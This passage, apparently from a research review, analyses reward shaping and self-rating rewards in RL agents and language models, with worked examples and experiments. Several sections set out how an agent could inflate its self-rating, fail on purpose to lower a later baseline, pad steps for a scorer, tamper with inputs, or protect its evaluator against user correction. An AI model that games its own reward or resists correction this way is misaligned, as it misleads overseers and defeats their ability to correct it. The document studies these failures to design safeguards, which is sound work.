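If both parents always agree, the child's learning is uninfluenceable, because asking either of them reveals the same fact. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask. If each parent is independently equally likely to say either career, the process is unriggable, since the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. But the child can still influence the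 outcome, because when the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides the career.

A calibrated estimate of success changes by zero on average only while the agent follows its usual policy. Unriggability is stricter because it requires the expected reward function to change by zero on average after every possible action. An agent's actions should affect its chance of success but not what counts as success.

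A riggable process can lead an agent to accept a sure loss. Suppose that asking the mother costs 1 by either standard. The child still asks her, because that earns 9 and asking the father would earn only 1. Yet asking the father is better by both standards (10 instead of 9 by the banker's, and 1 instead of 0 by the doctor's). Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent never accepts such a loss if the process is unriggable, and that for every riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions makes the optimal agent accept one.

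An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. The chance of a reward for a white win remains one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent can still gain from the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

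Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has the same expected rewards as some uninfluenceable process on a larger set of possible environments. The equivalent process may use reward functions that nobody intended, so the chess player isn't necessarily harmless. For the two independent parents, the equivalent process might use 1.5 times the banker's reward minus 0.5 times the doctor's when both parents say "banker".

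### Four cases for a progress reward

These models reward the current situation, not a change in the agent's own rating, and Everitt and colleagues explicitly leave intrinsic objectives for later work. The closest result to the self-rating case is in Africa and Ting (2026), *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that one action always manipulates the measurement and earns 1, and that honest work earns at most some amount r below 1. Manipulating now is then better than working now by at least 1 − r for any discount factor below 1, because working earns at most r on this step and cannot lead to a better future than manipulating does.

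They apply this to a language model that writes an answer, grades it, and receives the grade as its reward. The model earns more by giving a nonsensical answer a grade of 1 than by honestly giving a good answer 0.8. They also tested this setting experimentally.

The argument requires an action that earns the maximum reward on every step. No such action exists when the reward is the change in a bounded rating, because a rating that has reached 1 cannot rise further. What an agent can gain by inflating its rating then depends on whether it also receives a task reward and whether the terminal potential is fixed at zero. The following analysis of the four combinations is derived here from the telescoping sum, not taken from any of these papers.

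Suppose that γ is 1, that the agent's initial self-rating is 0.5, and that it can inflate its self-rating but not its task reward. The program gives a state the same self-rating on arrival and departure, so the agent gains nothing from mismatched versions of the evaluator. The intermediate self-ratings cancel, and the total reward is the task reward plus the final self-rating minus 0.5. On an honest route, the agent does the task as well as it can, earns a task reward of 1, and ends with a self-rating of 0.6. On an inflating route, it spends some of its effort on the self-rating, earns a task reward of 0.8, and ends with a self-rating of 1.0.

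| Task reward | Terminal potential | Honest route | Inflating route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Fixed at zero | 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.8 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.3 | Honest |
| Present | Free | 1 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 1.1 | 0.8 + 1.0 − 0.5 = 1.3 | Inflating |
| Absent | Fixed at zero | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | Neither |
| Absent | Free | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 | 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | Inflating |

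When there is a task reward and the terminal potential is zero, the agent gains nothing by inflating its ratings. Whatever ratings it gives, the two routes rank in the same order as under the task reward alone.

If the final rating is not fixed, the inflating route earns more total reward whenever it raises the rating by more than it lowers the task reward. Here it raises the rating by 0.4 and lowers the task reward by 0.2. Giving the progress reward any weight below one half would make the honest route score higher. But the safe weight depends on how much task reward the agent loses for each unit of inflation, which the designer is unlikely to know.

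Without a task reward, setting the terminal potential to zero gives every policy the same total reward. The agent then has no incentive to inflate its self-rating, but it also has no incentive to do the task, so what it learns depends on its starting estimates, its exploration and chance. The same is true of a task that never ends, under the conditions of the theorem for fixed potentials. If the terminal potential is instead left free, the progress reward favours policies that end with the highest self-rating.

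A high final rating is harmless if it is accurate. If the agent rated its work at 1 on the honest route and 0.8 on the other, the totals without a task reward would be 0.5 and 0.3, as in the first row of the table. But the final rating has to stay accurate on every route the agent might take, including those it takes to change the rating.

Rewarding changes in the self-rating still limits how much an agent can gain by manipulating it. Ring and Orseau's agent can collect a reward of 1 on every step for as long as it runs, while an agent whose self-rating starts at 0.5 can gain at most 0.5 per episode from that rating. If the program rewarded rises and ignored falls, the agent could again collect unlimited reward by using a delusion box to switch the rating between 0 and 1.

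### Where the safe combination can fail

Adding shaping rewards with a terminal potential of zero to a task reward preserves optimal behaviour if the agent maximises its total reward within one episode and can't affect its self-assessed rating at the start. An agent that plans across several episodes may be able to affect its starting rating in the next one. The shaping rewards subtract this rating from each episode's total, so the agent benefits from starting with a low one.

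Suppose the evaluator bases its opening rating on recent results. An agent that deliberately fails one episode gives up a task reward of 1. If its opening rating then falls from 0.5 to 0.1, each later episode is worth 0.4 more while the rating stays there. After three such episodes, the agent has gained 1.2, more than the 1 it gave up. An accurate evaluator would soon raise the rating again as the agent succeeded, so this strategy works best when the evaluator learns slowly or the agent can keep the rating low in some other way.

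A program can remove this incentive by treating the reset between episodes as one more step, which takes the agent from a potential of zero to its new opening rating. Programs that compute progress only within episodes omit this step. When it is included, the agent receives the opening rating at the start of the episode and gives it back by the end, so a lower opening rating brings no advantage. This agrees with the theorem of Lidayan and colleagues for whole learning lifetimes, in which the shaping reward applies to every step in the agent's history.

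A short-sighted learner has the opposite problem. On the inflating route, the rating rises by 0.5 at once, and the agent loses the rating of 1.0 only when the episode ends. A learner that weighs only immediate reward therefore compares a gain of 0.5 with the honest route's 0.1. A milder version arises when the shaping formula leaves out the learner's discount. If the episode ends ten steps after the rise and the learner discounts by 0.9 per step, the inflating route is worth 0.43 and the honest route 0.24.

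Putting the discount back restores the correct order. But for a learner with a discount factor of 0, the shaping reward becomes −Φ(current state), which is the same for every action. The agent then has no incentive to inflate its rating, but the rating also gives it no guidance.

The agent may also influence the task reward. Suppose a glowing self-assessment persuades the user to record a task reward of 1.2 on the inflating route instead of 0.8. The inflating route then earns 0.7 in the safe combination, while the honest route earns 0.5 as before. The theorem for potential-based shaping still holds, because tampering is already optimal for the task reward that the agent receives.

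### Judging plans by the present evaluator

An agent has less reason to change its evaluator if it judges every plan by the evaluator it has now. Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on *Gödel machines*, programs that can rewrite any part of themselves. An ordinary agent scores each future state with whichever reward function it will have at that time. Under Schmidhuber's proposal, the agent simulates future states and scores them all with its present reward function.

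With no task reward and a free terminal potential, an agent might inflate its rating by retraining its evaluator. If the present evaluator would give the resulting work only 0.5, the inflating route now earns 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The honest route still earns 0.1, so the agent prefers honest work.

As a side effect, the remedy gives the agent a reason to protect its current evaluator if it expects that a later one would make it act differently. In the grid with rocks and diamonds, such an agent avoids the user, keeps its mistaken reward function and collects rocks. Hibbard likewise proves, under some standard assumptions, that agents able to rewrite their utility functions will choose not to, which is reassuring only if the original function is right.

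Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can instead plan as if it will keep following its current evaluator, even if that evaluator later changes. It then has no reason to protect or alter the evaluator. In the grid, it neither avoids the user nor steps on the control tiles, so the user corrects the reward function and the agent collects diamonds. They suggest that Q-learning may naturally work this way, while some variants of Sarsa, a related algorithm, may produce agents that protect their evaluator.

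This result assumes that the evaluator affects the world only through the agent's actions. A self-rating agent can easily violate this assumption. If users see the agent's ratings and stop checking its work when the ratings are high, the agent may have a reason to alter its evaluator to influence the users.

The most serious objection is that the remedy doesn't address input tampering. The agent still earns 0.5 if it inflates its rating with a misleading report that the current evaluator accepts. Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine would also use the delusion box.

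### Freezing the evaluator

Designers can prevent changes to the evaluator by training it in advance and storing a copy that the agent can't modify. This also restores the conditions of the theorem for fixed potentials.

Without a task reward, a frozen evaluator keeps all its mistakes, so in the grid it would reward rocks forever. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a person who stays involved in training can correct the reward as the agent discovers ways to exploit it. Freezing the evaluator rules out such corrections. But they also expect that a learning process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. Designers therefore have to choose between an evaluator they can correct but the agent may be able to steer, and one they must get right in advance.

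An agent can still feed false information to a frozen evaluator. Hibbard proposes that an agent should judge the world by its internal model of it, not by its latest observations. He gives the example of his dogs, which he can't see or hear but believes are resting happily in the kitchen. Because he cares about the dogs and not about his observations of them, he has a reason to avoid anything that would make his beliefs about them less accurate.

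Everitt and colleagues test this idea on a second version of the grid, in which the agent can stick pictures of diamonds on its own camera lens. An agent that rewards itself for the diamonds it sees covers its field of view with pictures and goes to the goal area. An agent whose model tracks where the real diamonds are can instead be rewarded according to that model, so the pictures earn it no reward.

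A frozen evaluator can misinterpret a world model that the agent learns itself, because further training can change how the model represents the same belief. The agent might represent a 90% belief that the task is complete as (0.9, 0.1) at first and as (0.1, 0.9) later, and the evaluator would then reward the opposite of what it did before. Hibbard suggests giving the agent descriptions of the things that matter, such as particular people, and matching these to structures in the learned model. He acknowledges that a description may match nothing, and that he demonstrates the approach with two examples but does not prove that it works for a broad class of agents.

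Everitt and colleagues also prove that a frozen evaluator with access to the full record of actions and observations can always avoid the problem in principle, if some fixed plan reliably completes the task. The evaluator gives a reward only while the agent follows that plan. In the grid with the camera, the plan is one step up, one or more to the right, and then stop. They concede that this has little practical use, because a designer who knew the plan could program it directly.

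### Taking the evaluation from outside the agent's reach

If an agent's rating comes from a source it can't affect, the agent can learn about the rating but can't influence it. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a reward function in an envelope. If someone wrote the function an hour ago, an agent told to maximise it can't change it. If the function is due to be written in an hour, the agent can write it itself. But if the instruction refers to the function that would have been written had nobody switched the agent on, writing a different one achieves nothing.

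This *counterfactual* method turns any learning process into an uninfluenceable one. The designer chooses a fixed default policy, and the agent maximises the reward function that the process would have produced if the agent had followed that policy. The agent's real actions can't change that function, although they can help the agent learn what it is.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the method with Q-learning in a small grid. The agent started one square from the father and two from the mother, with money worth 10 on one side and a stethoscope worth 1 on the other, and every move reduced the reward by 0.1. The default policy was to go to the mother, so the counterfactual agent adopted the answer she would give. The ordinary agent gave both careers equal weight until it reached a parent, then adopted that parent's answer.

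When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the ordinary agent went straight for the money without asking. This was worth 4.9 by its own standard but −0.1 by the parents'. The counterfactual agent went straight to the stethoscope for 0.9. When the parents' answers were independent, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was nearer, and earned 2.45 by the mother's standard, compared with 5.0 for the counterfactual agent. These comparisons illustrate how an agent can exploit its own learning process. They give little evidence that a counterfactual rule would lead to the right standard in practice, because they take the mother's answer as correct by definition.

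The method's main weakness is that the agent has to predict events that never happen. Everitt and colleagues note that this may require a lot of computation, and that the agent may ignore a genuine correction if the user would not have made it under the default policy. For example, if a user notices a problem only because of something the agent did, the user's correction could have no effect.

Another proposed agent treats the user's true wishes as unknown and feedback as evidence about them. Such an agent has no reason to falsify the feedback, since false evidence would only mislead it. But its designers have to specify in advance how feedback relates to what the user wants, because the agent never observes the true reward and so can't learn this from experience. If the designers get it wrong, the agent may dismiss valid corrections. It may also value information so highly that it uses unacceptable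 means to get it, such as interrogating the user by force.

A self-assessed progress rating has to respond to the quality of the agent's work, so the agent must be able to affect it through that work. But the agent must not be able to change the standard or the means of checking the work against it. An earlier frozen copy of the agent could supply the standard, but it would still have to rely on evidence that the present agent produces. Avoiding that reliance would require a check from outside the agent, and the reward would then no longer be fully self-assessed.

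## Experiments in games and simulated control

Proofs of policy invariance don't establish how fast an agent learns or how good its policy is when training stops. Video games and small simulated worlds let researchers measure both, because the program records the true score independently of the agent's self-assessment.

### Atari games and the agent's own value estimate

In bootstrapped shaping, the potential is the agent's current value estimate multiplied by a scale η. Adamczyk and colleagues tested it on 40 Atari games. Their baseline was DQN, a form of Q-learning that replaces the table of estimates with a neural network, and they added the shaping by changing one line of its code. They tested scales of 0 (the baseline), 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10, with five runs for each combination of game and scale. Every agent trained for 10 million steps with γ = 0.99.

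For each game, they compared the baseline with the non-zero scale that had the highest mean score. By this measure, shaping raised the score by more than 10% in 21 games, and by more than 100% in five of those. It lowered the score in six games.

This comparison favours shaping, because it sets the best of six results against a single baseline result and uses the same runs to choose the scale and to report the gain. If shaping did nothing and the seven averages for each game differed only by chance, the baseline would come first in about six of the 40 games, the same as the number in which shaping did harm. The best of six equally noisy averages also lies about 1.3 standard errors above the true mean, so if the standard error were 8% of the score, a useless method would appear to gain about 10%. Chance is a less likely explanation for gains of over 100%, but a fair estimate of any gain would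 need new runs at the chosen scale.

Using one scale for all the games allows much less of this kind of selection. The median score across the games then rose from 45% to 60% of human level, and the best overall scale was near 2. The speed-up was already substantial after about 1.5 million steps, and several scales gave a lasting improvement.

Even the smallest positive scale tested is about a hundred times the limit set by the convergence theorem. As in the tabular tests, large scales may help because they shrink errors shared by every state, though the Atari runs don't test that explanation. At η = 2, such an error would halve in 23 sweeps through a table, instead of 69 without shaping.

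These experiments don't test policy invariance. A higher score after 10 million steps shows that an agent has learned more, but the agent may still be far from optimal. DQN also reduces every reward to −1, 0 or 1, so even the unshaped agent isn't trained to maximise the game's actual score.

Adamczyk and colleagues found that taking the potential from DQN's rapidly changing network worked far better than taking it from the second, slowly updated copy that DQN keeps to stabilise learning. This was unexpected, because the slower copy might seem the natural source for a steady potential. They also tested the method on Pendulum, a simulated control task with continuous actions, using a different algorithm and 20 runs for each scale. Shaping again improved on the baseline, and the exact scale made little difference over a range of large values.

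### Exploration bonuses in grid worlds

An exploration bonus can help an agent find a goal but also encourage it to take longer getting there. Forbes and colleagues tested whether their conversion methods, which take the bonus back, prevent this delay while still helping the agent find the goal. In their DoorKey task, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach the far corner of an 8-by-8 grid. It sees only part of the grid and has at most 640 steps. The task gives a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing before.

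The bonus was a constant α divided by the number of times the agent had been in its current position during that episode, with separate counts for when it was carrying the key. The agents had a memory and trained for 10 million steps with PPO, a common algorithm that makes small changes to a policy. The table shows the average number of steps per episode at the end of training. In the three corrected versions, the program also subtracted the average bonus from each bonus.

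| Reward scheme | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 35.9 | 634.8 | 634.8 |
| Uncorrected bonus | 37.3 | 60.5 | 62.0 |
| Bonus taken back at the end | 36.4 | 51.8 | 51.2 |
| Bonus taken back ten steps later | 36.8 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| Bonus taken back one step later | 36.9 | 36.3 | 37.5 |

With γ = 0.995, an agent without a bonus almost never reached the goal. An agent with the uncorrected bonus reached it, but took more than 60 steps when about 37 were enough. Taking each bonus back after one or ten steps removed nearly all the extra steps. This correction could also speed up learning. In the last setting, the agent with the uncorrected bonus needed about 6.1 million steps to settle, while the one with the ten-step correction needed 1.2 million.

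Subtracting all of the bonus at the end of the episode also preserves the optimal policies, but agents trained this way ended up with routes of more than 50 steps. Forbes and colleagues suggest that a correction so long after the bonus leaves the agent misled for too long. Without subtraction of the average bonus, this version failed completely in both settings with γ = 0.995. The one-step version without that subtraction failed in one of these settings and had the shortest route of all, 35.7 steps, in the other. All of these schemes have the same optimal policies, so a designer can't use policy invariance to choose among them.

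The differences between the uncorrected bonus and the best corrections are statistically significant, but the evidence is weaker than this significance suggests. The reported spread is across 16 copies of the task running in parallel, each with its own layouts, and Forbes and colleagues do not report how many separate training runs they did. Another run from a different random start might rank the schemes differently.

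The other test, Cliff Walking, did have ten runs per method. The agent walks along the edge of a cliff to a goal, losing 1 for each step and 100 for a fall, and gaining 100 at the goal. The best route takes 13 steps and earns 88. The bonus was the prediction error from *random network distillation* (RND), in which one network learns to predict the output of another with fixed random weights. This error is large in unfamiliar states.

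A tabular Q-learning agent without a bonus found the best route after about 500 episodes, so this task tests only whether a correction can stop an unnecessary bonus from doing harm. In the first published version, Forbes and colleagues reported that the agent never reached the goal with uncorrected RND, or when it gave its bonuses back at the end without subtracting the average. When it did subtract the average, it matched the return of the agent without a bonus.

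In the fuller version of the work, the agent with uncorrected RND did reach the goal, but it took about 4,000 episodes to earn returns similar to the other agents', and its final route was slightly longer than necessary. Only the agent without a bonus and the two with one-step corrections found the 13-step route in every run. Both versions support the claim that the raw bonus distracts the agent, but their results differ on whether it prevents success or only delays it.

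A test on a longer cliff, with 50 columns, was meant to show that a corrected bonus can also help. In the first version, the agent with the end-of-episode correction earned significantly more than the agent without a bonus, although no agent learned a stable route. The apparent benefit largely disappeared in the fuller version, where plain Q-learning could solve the task without a bonus. Agents of every type reached the goal, and their final routes differed by about one step on average.

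### Montezuma's Revenge

Episodes in these grid worlds last at most a few hundred steps, while an episode of Montezuma's Revenge can last 4,500 steps. In this Atari game, the player explores a large set of rooms and rarely scores. Forbes and colleagues used it to compare their action-dependent method with the earlier corrections and with plain RND. All the agents trained with PPO and received the RND bonus in some form.

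Taking the bonus back at the end failed immediately. With γ = 0.99 and 4,500 steps, correcting for the delay multiplies the earliest bonuses by more than 10¹⁹ in the final penalty. Forbes and colleagues observed penalties of about this size, after which the agent put all its probability on standing still and never scored a point. They ran each of the two versions of this method only once, but the cause is clear from the arithmetic.

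Subtracting each bonus one step later avoids the explosion. The method still scored significantly lower than uncorrected RND, with ten runs for each of its two versions and 20 for RND. A third correction adapted policy invariant explicit shaping, reducing the bonus to zero by halfway through training. It did well at first, but got worse as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. It scored lower than RND, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059).

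The action-dependent method changes a bonus only when the agent's value estimates imply that the bonus would alter which action is best. All three variants had higher average scores than RND over 20 runs each and clearly beat the earlier corrections. The most successful variant starts with the raw bonus and phases in the correction during training, because the value estimates are poor early on. Its advantage over RND was significant at p = 0.038. Forbes and colleagues report no significant advantage over RND for the basic variant.

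A result of p = 0.038 for the best of three variants, in one game, is modest evidence of an improvement. The stronger finding is that the action-dependent method kept the benefit of the bonus where earlier corrections lost it. Results from this game can't establish whether the method also kept the optimal policy, because none of the agents came near a known optimum and scores can rise even if the bonus has changed which policy is best.

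The fading bonus did well early on, while the agent was still using RND but with a smaller bonus. This suggests that the standard bonus may have been too large from the start, which could also explain part of the results. When Forbes and colleagues halved the initial bonus in the phased variant, the agent learned faster. A fairer baseline would therefore be RND with a bonus tuned to the game.

### Potentials based on what the agent has learned

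Lidayan and colleagues ran smaller experiments in which the best behaviour is known. In one, an outer training process adjusted an agent's learning algorithm over many trials. In each trial, the agent had ten pulls on two levers, one paying out with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and it didn't know which was which. Without shaping, agents early in training spent too many pulls comparing the levers.

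To encourage agents to settle on a lever sooner, Lidayan and colleagues used the number of pulls on whichever lever had paid out first. Used as a potential, this count helped the outer process find good agents faster, and these agents still approached the optimal strategy. Used as a direct reward, it produced agents that stuck with the first winning lever regardless of later results, even though that lever is sometimes the wrong one. When the first pull pays out, for example, the agent has chosen the poor lever one time in ten. The results were averaged over ten runs for each method.

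In another test, only one of 100 levers gave a reward, worth 10. A DQN agent received a potential equal to the number of different levers it had tried. It tried more levers than an unshaped agent. After finding the right lever, it pulled that lever every time, because the potential had stopped rising. This result, from 32 runs, fits the theorem for bounded potentials that never fall.

An agent kept leaving the winning lever when it received a bonus for variety, set at ten times the entropy of its last ten pulls. If the agent always pulls the winning lever, the bonus is zero. If it pulls another lever once in every ten pulls, its average task reward falls from 10 to 9, but the bonus is about 3.3 on every step, using natural logarithms. Sometimes pulling a wrong lever therefore gives a higher combined reward than always pulling the winning one, so further training would not correct the behaviour.

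Mountain Car shows why a potential that preserves optimal behaviour may still be useless. A car starts in a valley, and its engine is too weak to drive straight up to the goal, so it has to rock back and forth to gain momentum. It receives a reward of −1 on each step, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. Lidayan and colleagues trained PPO agents with three rewards based on the car's distance from the bottom of the valley, with ten runs for each.

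With the distance itself as a reward, the agent drove the car higher early in training, but then learned to avoid the goal because reaching it would end the rewards. With the distance as an ordinary potential, the agent didn't learn to avoid the goal, but it learned no faster than without shaping. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that the penalty for rolling back cancelled the earlier encouragement too soon. The agent reached the goal soonest with a potential based on the greatest distance reached at any time in training. This potential doesn't fall when the car rolls back, so the agent can gather momentum without a penalty.

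The program smoothed this record over time because the car sometimes set a record by luck before it could repeat it. The smoothed record still meets the theorem's conditions because, like the original, it never falls. But in both the 100-lever task and Mountain Car, people who knew what was worth discovering had chosen the measure of progress. An agent would find it much harder to choose one itself.

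### Why adding a constant matters

Adding the same constant to the potential of every non-final state does not change which policies are optimal, but it can determine whether an agent learns anything. Müller and Kudenko showed this first in a grid where the potential was based on the distance to the goal, with γ = 0.95 and five runs for each setting. When the only reward was 1 at the goal, tabular agents found the best route within 250,000 steps only if the constant matched their starting estimates.

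When the same agents instead lost 1 on every step, some runs with the matching constant learned the route very quickly, but others didn't learn it at all. For starting estimates of zero, that constant is −20, which cancels the loss on ordinary steps. The last step brings an extra 20 because the final potential is zero. The program also gave this extra 20 when an episode ran out of time, and some agents kept returning to wherever a previous episode had stopped.

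Müller and Kudenko repeated the test with DQN on two control tasks, with ten runs for each constant. In Cart Pole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. It earns a reward of 1 per step, and the episode ends if the pole tips too far or the cart leaves its track. The potential increased as the pole got closer to vertical. The agent learned faster and better than without shaping when the constant was zero or positive, but hardly learned to balance the pole when it was negative.

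The size of the rewards explains the failure. With a constant of −100 and γ = 0.99, the shaping reward increases by 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1 on an ordinary step and by 0 + 100 = 100 on the step where the pole falls. An agent that drops the pole at once therefore gains 100, while one that balances it forever gains 1 on every step, which also has a discounted total of 100. Balancing for any time in between gives the same total. Because the constant adds the same amount in every case, as the theorem requires, the task reward still makes balancing the better policy.

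Müller and Kudenko found that untrained networks usually gave estimates between −1 and 1 in this task. The agent receives a reward of about 100 for dropping the pole and about 2 for keeping it up one more step. To prefer balancing, it has to learn that states with an upright pole are worth more than 100. It can learn this only gradually, as estimates pass back from one state to another. Until then, its estimates favour dropping the pole, so it gets little experience of balancing it.

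If the estimates are stored in a table, a designer could prevent this by starting each one at the right level, but in a neural network those starting values wouldn't last, because each update also changes the estimates for states the agent hasn't visited.

The best sign for the constant added to the potential depends on whether ending the episode is good or bad. In Mountain Car, where the agent loses 1 per step and should end the episode quickly, Müller and Kudenko used the car's speed as the potential. Of the constants they tried, only zero and −100 let DQN solve the task reliably. Adding −100 cancelled the penalty on each step and gave the best policies, but it would be disastrous in Cart Pole, where the agent should keep the episode going.

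These results also show that an ordinary potential, without memory of past records, can be enough in Mountain Car, although one failed in the experiments by Lidayan and colleagues. A potential based on speed rewards the car for rolling back down, because its speed rises as it descends, whereas one based on distance penalises that movement. The two studies used different learning algorithms, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the potential.

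### Rewarding improvement on past performance

SIBRE ("self-improvement based rewards"), a method from 2020, compares the agent with its own earlier results instead of rating its present situation. At the end of an episode, the agent receives its return minus a threshold, and the threshold then moves part of the way towards that return. An agent that keeps getting the same result receives a smaller reward each time, and one that gets worse receives a negative reward.

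In the following example, an agent gains nothing by doing badly first so that it can earn rewards for recovering. Suppose the threshold is 1 and moves halfway to each new return, and the agent could earn a return of 1 every time. If it deliberately earns 0 once, it receives a reward of −1 and the threshold falls to 0.5. Its next successes earn rewards of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. Their total approaches 1 but never exceeds it, so the agent can at best recover what it gave up, and it loses if it discounts later episodes or stops early.

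The same holds for any speed of adjustment. If the threshold moves by a fraction β of the difference, each reward equals the change in the threshold divided by β. Over many episodes, the rewards add up to the threshold's overall change divided by β, so the agent can't raise the total by lowering the threshold and raising it again. In the earlier example, by contrast, the agent could profit from a low opening rating because the rating stayed low for several episodes after the agent had started succeeding again.

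As with other progress rewards, the protection depends on giving the agent negative rewards when it loses progress. Without them, the agent could keep collecting reward by repeatedly failing and recovering.

The agent can't change the threshold within an episode, so without discounting the reward still ranks policies by their return. With discounting inside the episode, subtracting the threshold at the end has the same effect as giving every final state the same non-zero potential, so it can change the optimal policy. A positive threshold favours policies that end the episode later, because discounting shrinks the subtraction more the later it comes.

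### Potentials from a separate model

A potential can also come from a source other than the agent's own estimates and records. For example, a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, can rate how closely a camera image matches a written description of the goal. If the model is frozen and the program uses its ratings as a potential, the theorem for fixed potentials applies under its usual conditions, though the theorem may need to be extended to cover potentials that depend on the history.

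Such a model can give useful ratings from the first step, when the agent's own value estimates are still close to random. But because the model is frozen, its ratings don't improve with training, whereas a bootstrapped potential becomes more accurate as the agent learns the task. The agent can't retrain the model, but it might still be able to arrange a scene that looks like success on camera without completing the task.

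The agents in the Atari, grid-world and control experiments could not write their own ratings. A program outside their reach calculated the task reward, counted the visits and stored the records, and the agents could affect these only by playing. Researchers can use such tasks to measure how quickly an agent learns, how well it performs by the true reward, and whether a badly designed bonus distracts it. They need a different setting to test how an agent behaves when it can write its own rating.

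## Language models rewarded for growing confidence in an answer

A language model assigns a probability to any text, including any answer to a question. A training program can compute the probability of a particular answer before and after each step of the model's work, and reward the model when that probability rises. The model is then its own evaluator, as in bootstrapped shaping, although it never outputs a score.

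Researchers use these rewards mainly for agents that work over many *turns*. In each turn, the model writes some text, takes an action such as a web search, and receives a response.

### Why single turns need credit

Many of these agents learn through *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). GRPO runs the model several times on the same task, scores each run at the end, and compares each score with the group's average. It then makes everything the model wrote in an above-average run more likely, and everything in a below-average run less likely.

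*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a drawback of GRPO with a game in which a red cylinder is under one of four cups. An agent lifts cups 1 and 3, doesn't find it, and guesses between cups 2 and 4. If it guesses right in one run and wrong in another, GRPO encourages the two lifts in the first run and discourages the same two lifts in the second. The lucky guess also gets the same reward as an answer based on evidence.

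Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy (2026) prove a general version of this drawback in *ECHO*. No formula based only on a run's total reward can exactly recover the merit of a single turn if turns of different merit can lead to the same total. The proof concerns the error in one run. Over many runs, the luck averages out and useful increases in confidence still gain more credit than useless ones, so the main problem is slow and noisy learning.

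This disadvantage probably grows with the number of turns. In *AgentOPSD* (Li, 2026), the success rate of a model trained with GRPO on simulated household tasks fell by 2.91 percentage points for each extra turn a task needed, compared with 0.54 for a model whose credit was adjusted turn by turn. These figures come from only six types of task, which differ in more than length. Li's adjustment estimates how much each turn changed the chance of success, and uses the estimate only to enlarge or shrink the credit from the final result, never to reverse it.

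Another remedy is to have a second model score every step. In 2024, Gao and colleagues reported that a language model trained on the sum of such scores learned to exploit them by padding its solutions with steps that scored well but did not improve the solution. If every step scores 0.9, a two-step solution earns 1.8 and a ten-step one earns 9. Gao and colleagues bounded the gain by rewarding the difference between successive scores. The intermediate scores cancel when these differences are added, so padding no longer raises the total. Most of the methods below take the score from the agent's own probabilities or from the simulator instead of a separate model.

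### Belief in a known answer

ΔBelief-RL, which Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, introduced, trains a model to play Twenty Questions. The model has 20 turns to find a secret word by asking yes-or-no questions, which a second language model answers. After each answer, the program appends the prompt "Is the secret" to the conversation and reads the probability, b_t, that the model would continue with the secret word. The progress reward is

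log b_t − log b_{t−1}.

With natural logarithms, a rise in the secret word's probability from 0.01 to 0.02 earns a reward of 0.69, the same as a rise from 0.4 to 0.8. The logarithm therefore lets early questions earn reward while the word is still very unlikely.

Auzina and colleagues first checked whether this probability follows real progress. They had small Qwen3 models read games played by a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The probability the small models assigned to the secret word rose steadily, and it rose more in successful games. In a second check, the program tried eight candidate questions on every turn and kept the one that raised the probability most. This clearly improved the success rate, but it requires knowing the secret word, so it can't help a player in a real game.

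In training, the reward for each turn combined the final result of the game, 0.1 times any rise in belief, and penalties for repeated questions, bad formatting and long games. The program compared each turn with the same turn in 16 parallel games. The agents were Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, which had already learned from example games. They trained on 1,000 secret words and then played games with 433 new ones.

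| Training | Success, 1.7 billion parameters | Success, 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Example games only | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Reinforcement learning from whole games | 16.5% | 24.4% |
| ΔBelief-RL | 24.8% | 33.7% |

DeepSeek-V3.2, without any training on the game, succeeded 14.4% of the time. Auzina and colleagues also report 35.7% for their larger model against the same question-answerer, so differences of a point or two mean little. The gain over whole-game training is much larger, but it may not come from the belief reward alone, because ΔBelief-RL also judges turns separately.

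The agents seem to have learned a general skill in asking questions. With 50 questions allowed instead of 20, the larger model's lead over whole-game training grew to about 26 percentage points. It also led by 28.5 points in a murder mystery with five suspects and by 11.1 points in a simulated customer service task, though it had been trained on neither.

### What clipping removes

In ΔBelief-RL, the trainer supplies the correct answer, and the model being trained estimates how likely that answer is. Because the answer is fixed, every run on the same word starts from the same belief as long as the model doesn't change. If the reward were simply the change in log-belief at each turn, the rewards in a run would therefore add up to the final log-belief minus a constant. This would reward the agent for ending with a high belief in the correct answer, but it wouldn't meet the invariance theorem's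 requirement that the terminal potential be zero.

The actual reward loses this property because it ignores every fall in belief. A belief that goes from 0.1 to 0.4, back to 0.1 and up to 0.4 again earns 2.77, twice as much as a single rise. The same rule made the simulated bicycle ride in circles. There is less opportunity to exploit it here, since games are short, repeated questions carry a penalty, and an agent that doesn't know the secret word can't easily make its belief in that word rise and fall.

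Ignoring falls in log-probability also rewards unwarranted confidence. Suppose two words are equally likely to be the secret, and the wording of a question moves the model's probability for one of them from 0.5 to 0.9 without any new evidence. If that word is the secret, the log-probability of the correct word rises by 0.59. If the other word is the secret, it falls by 1.61. A reward equal to the plain difference averages −0.51 over the two cases, so it discourages the jump. With falls set to zero, the average reward is +0.29.

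Auzina and colleagues clipped the reward because large negative rewards otherwise outweighed the result of the game and made training unstable. The clipped reward also gave the best results of the versions they tried. They also describe clipping as a way to avoid penalising temporary drops in confidence, which a good question can cause.

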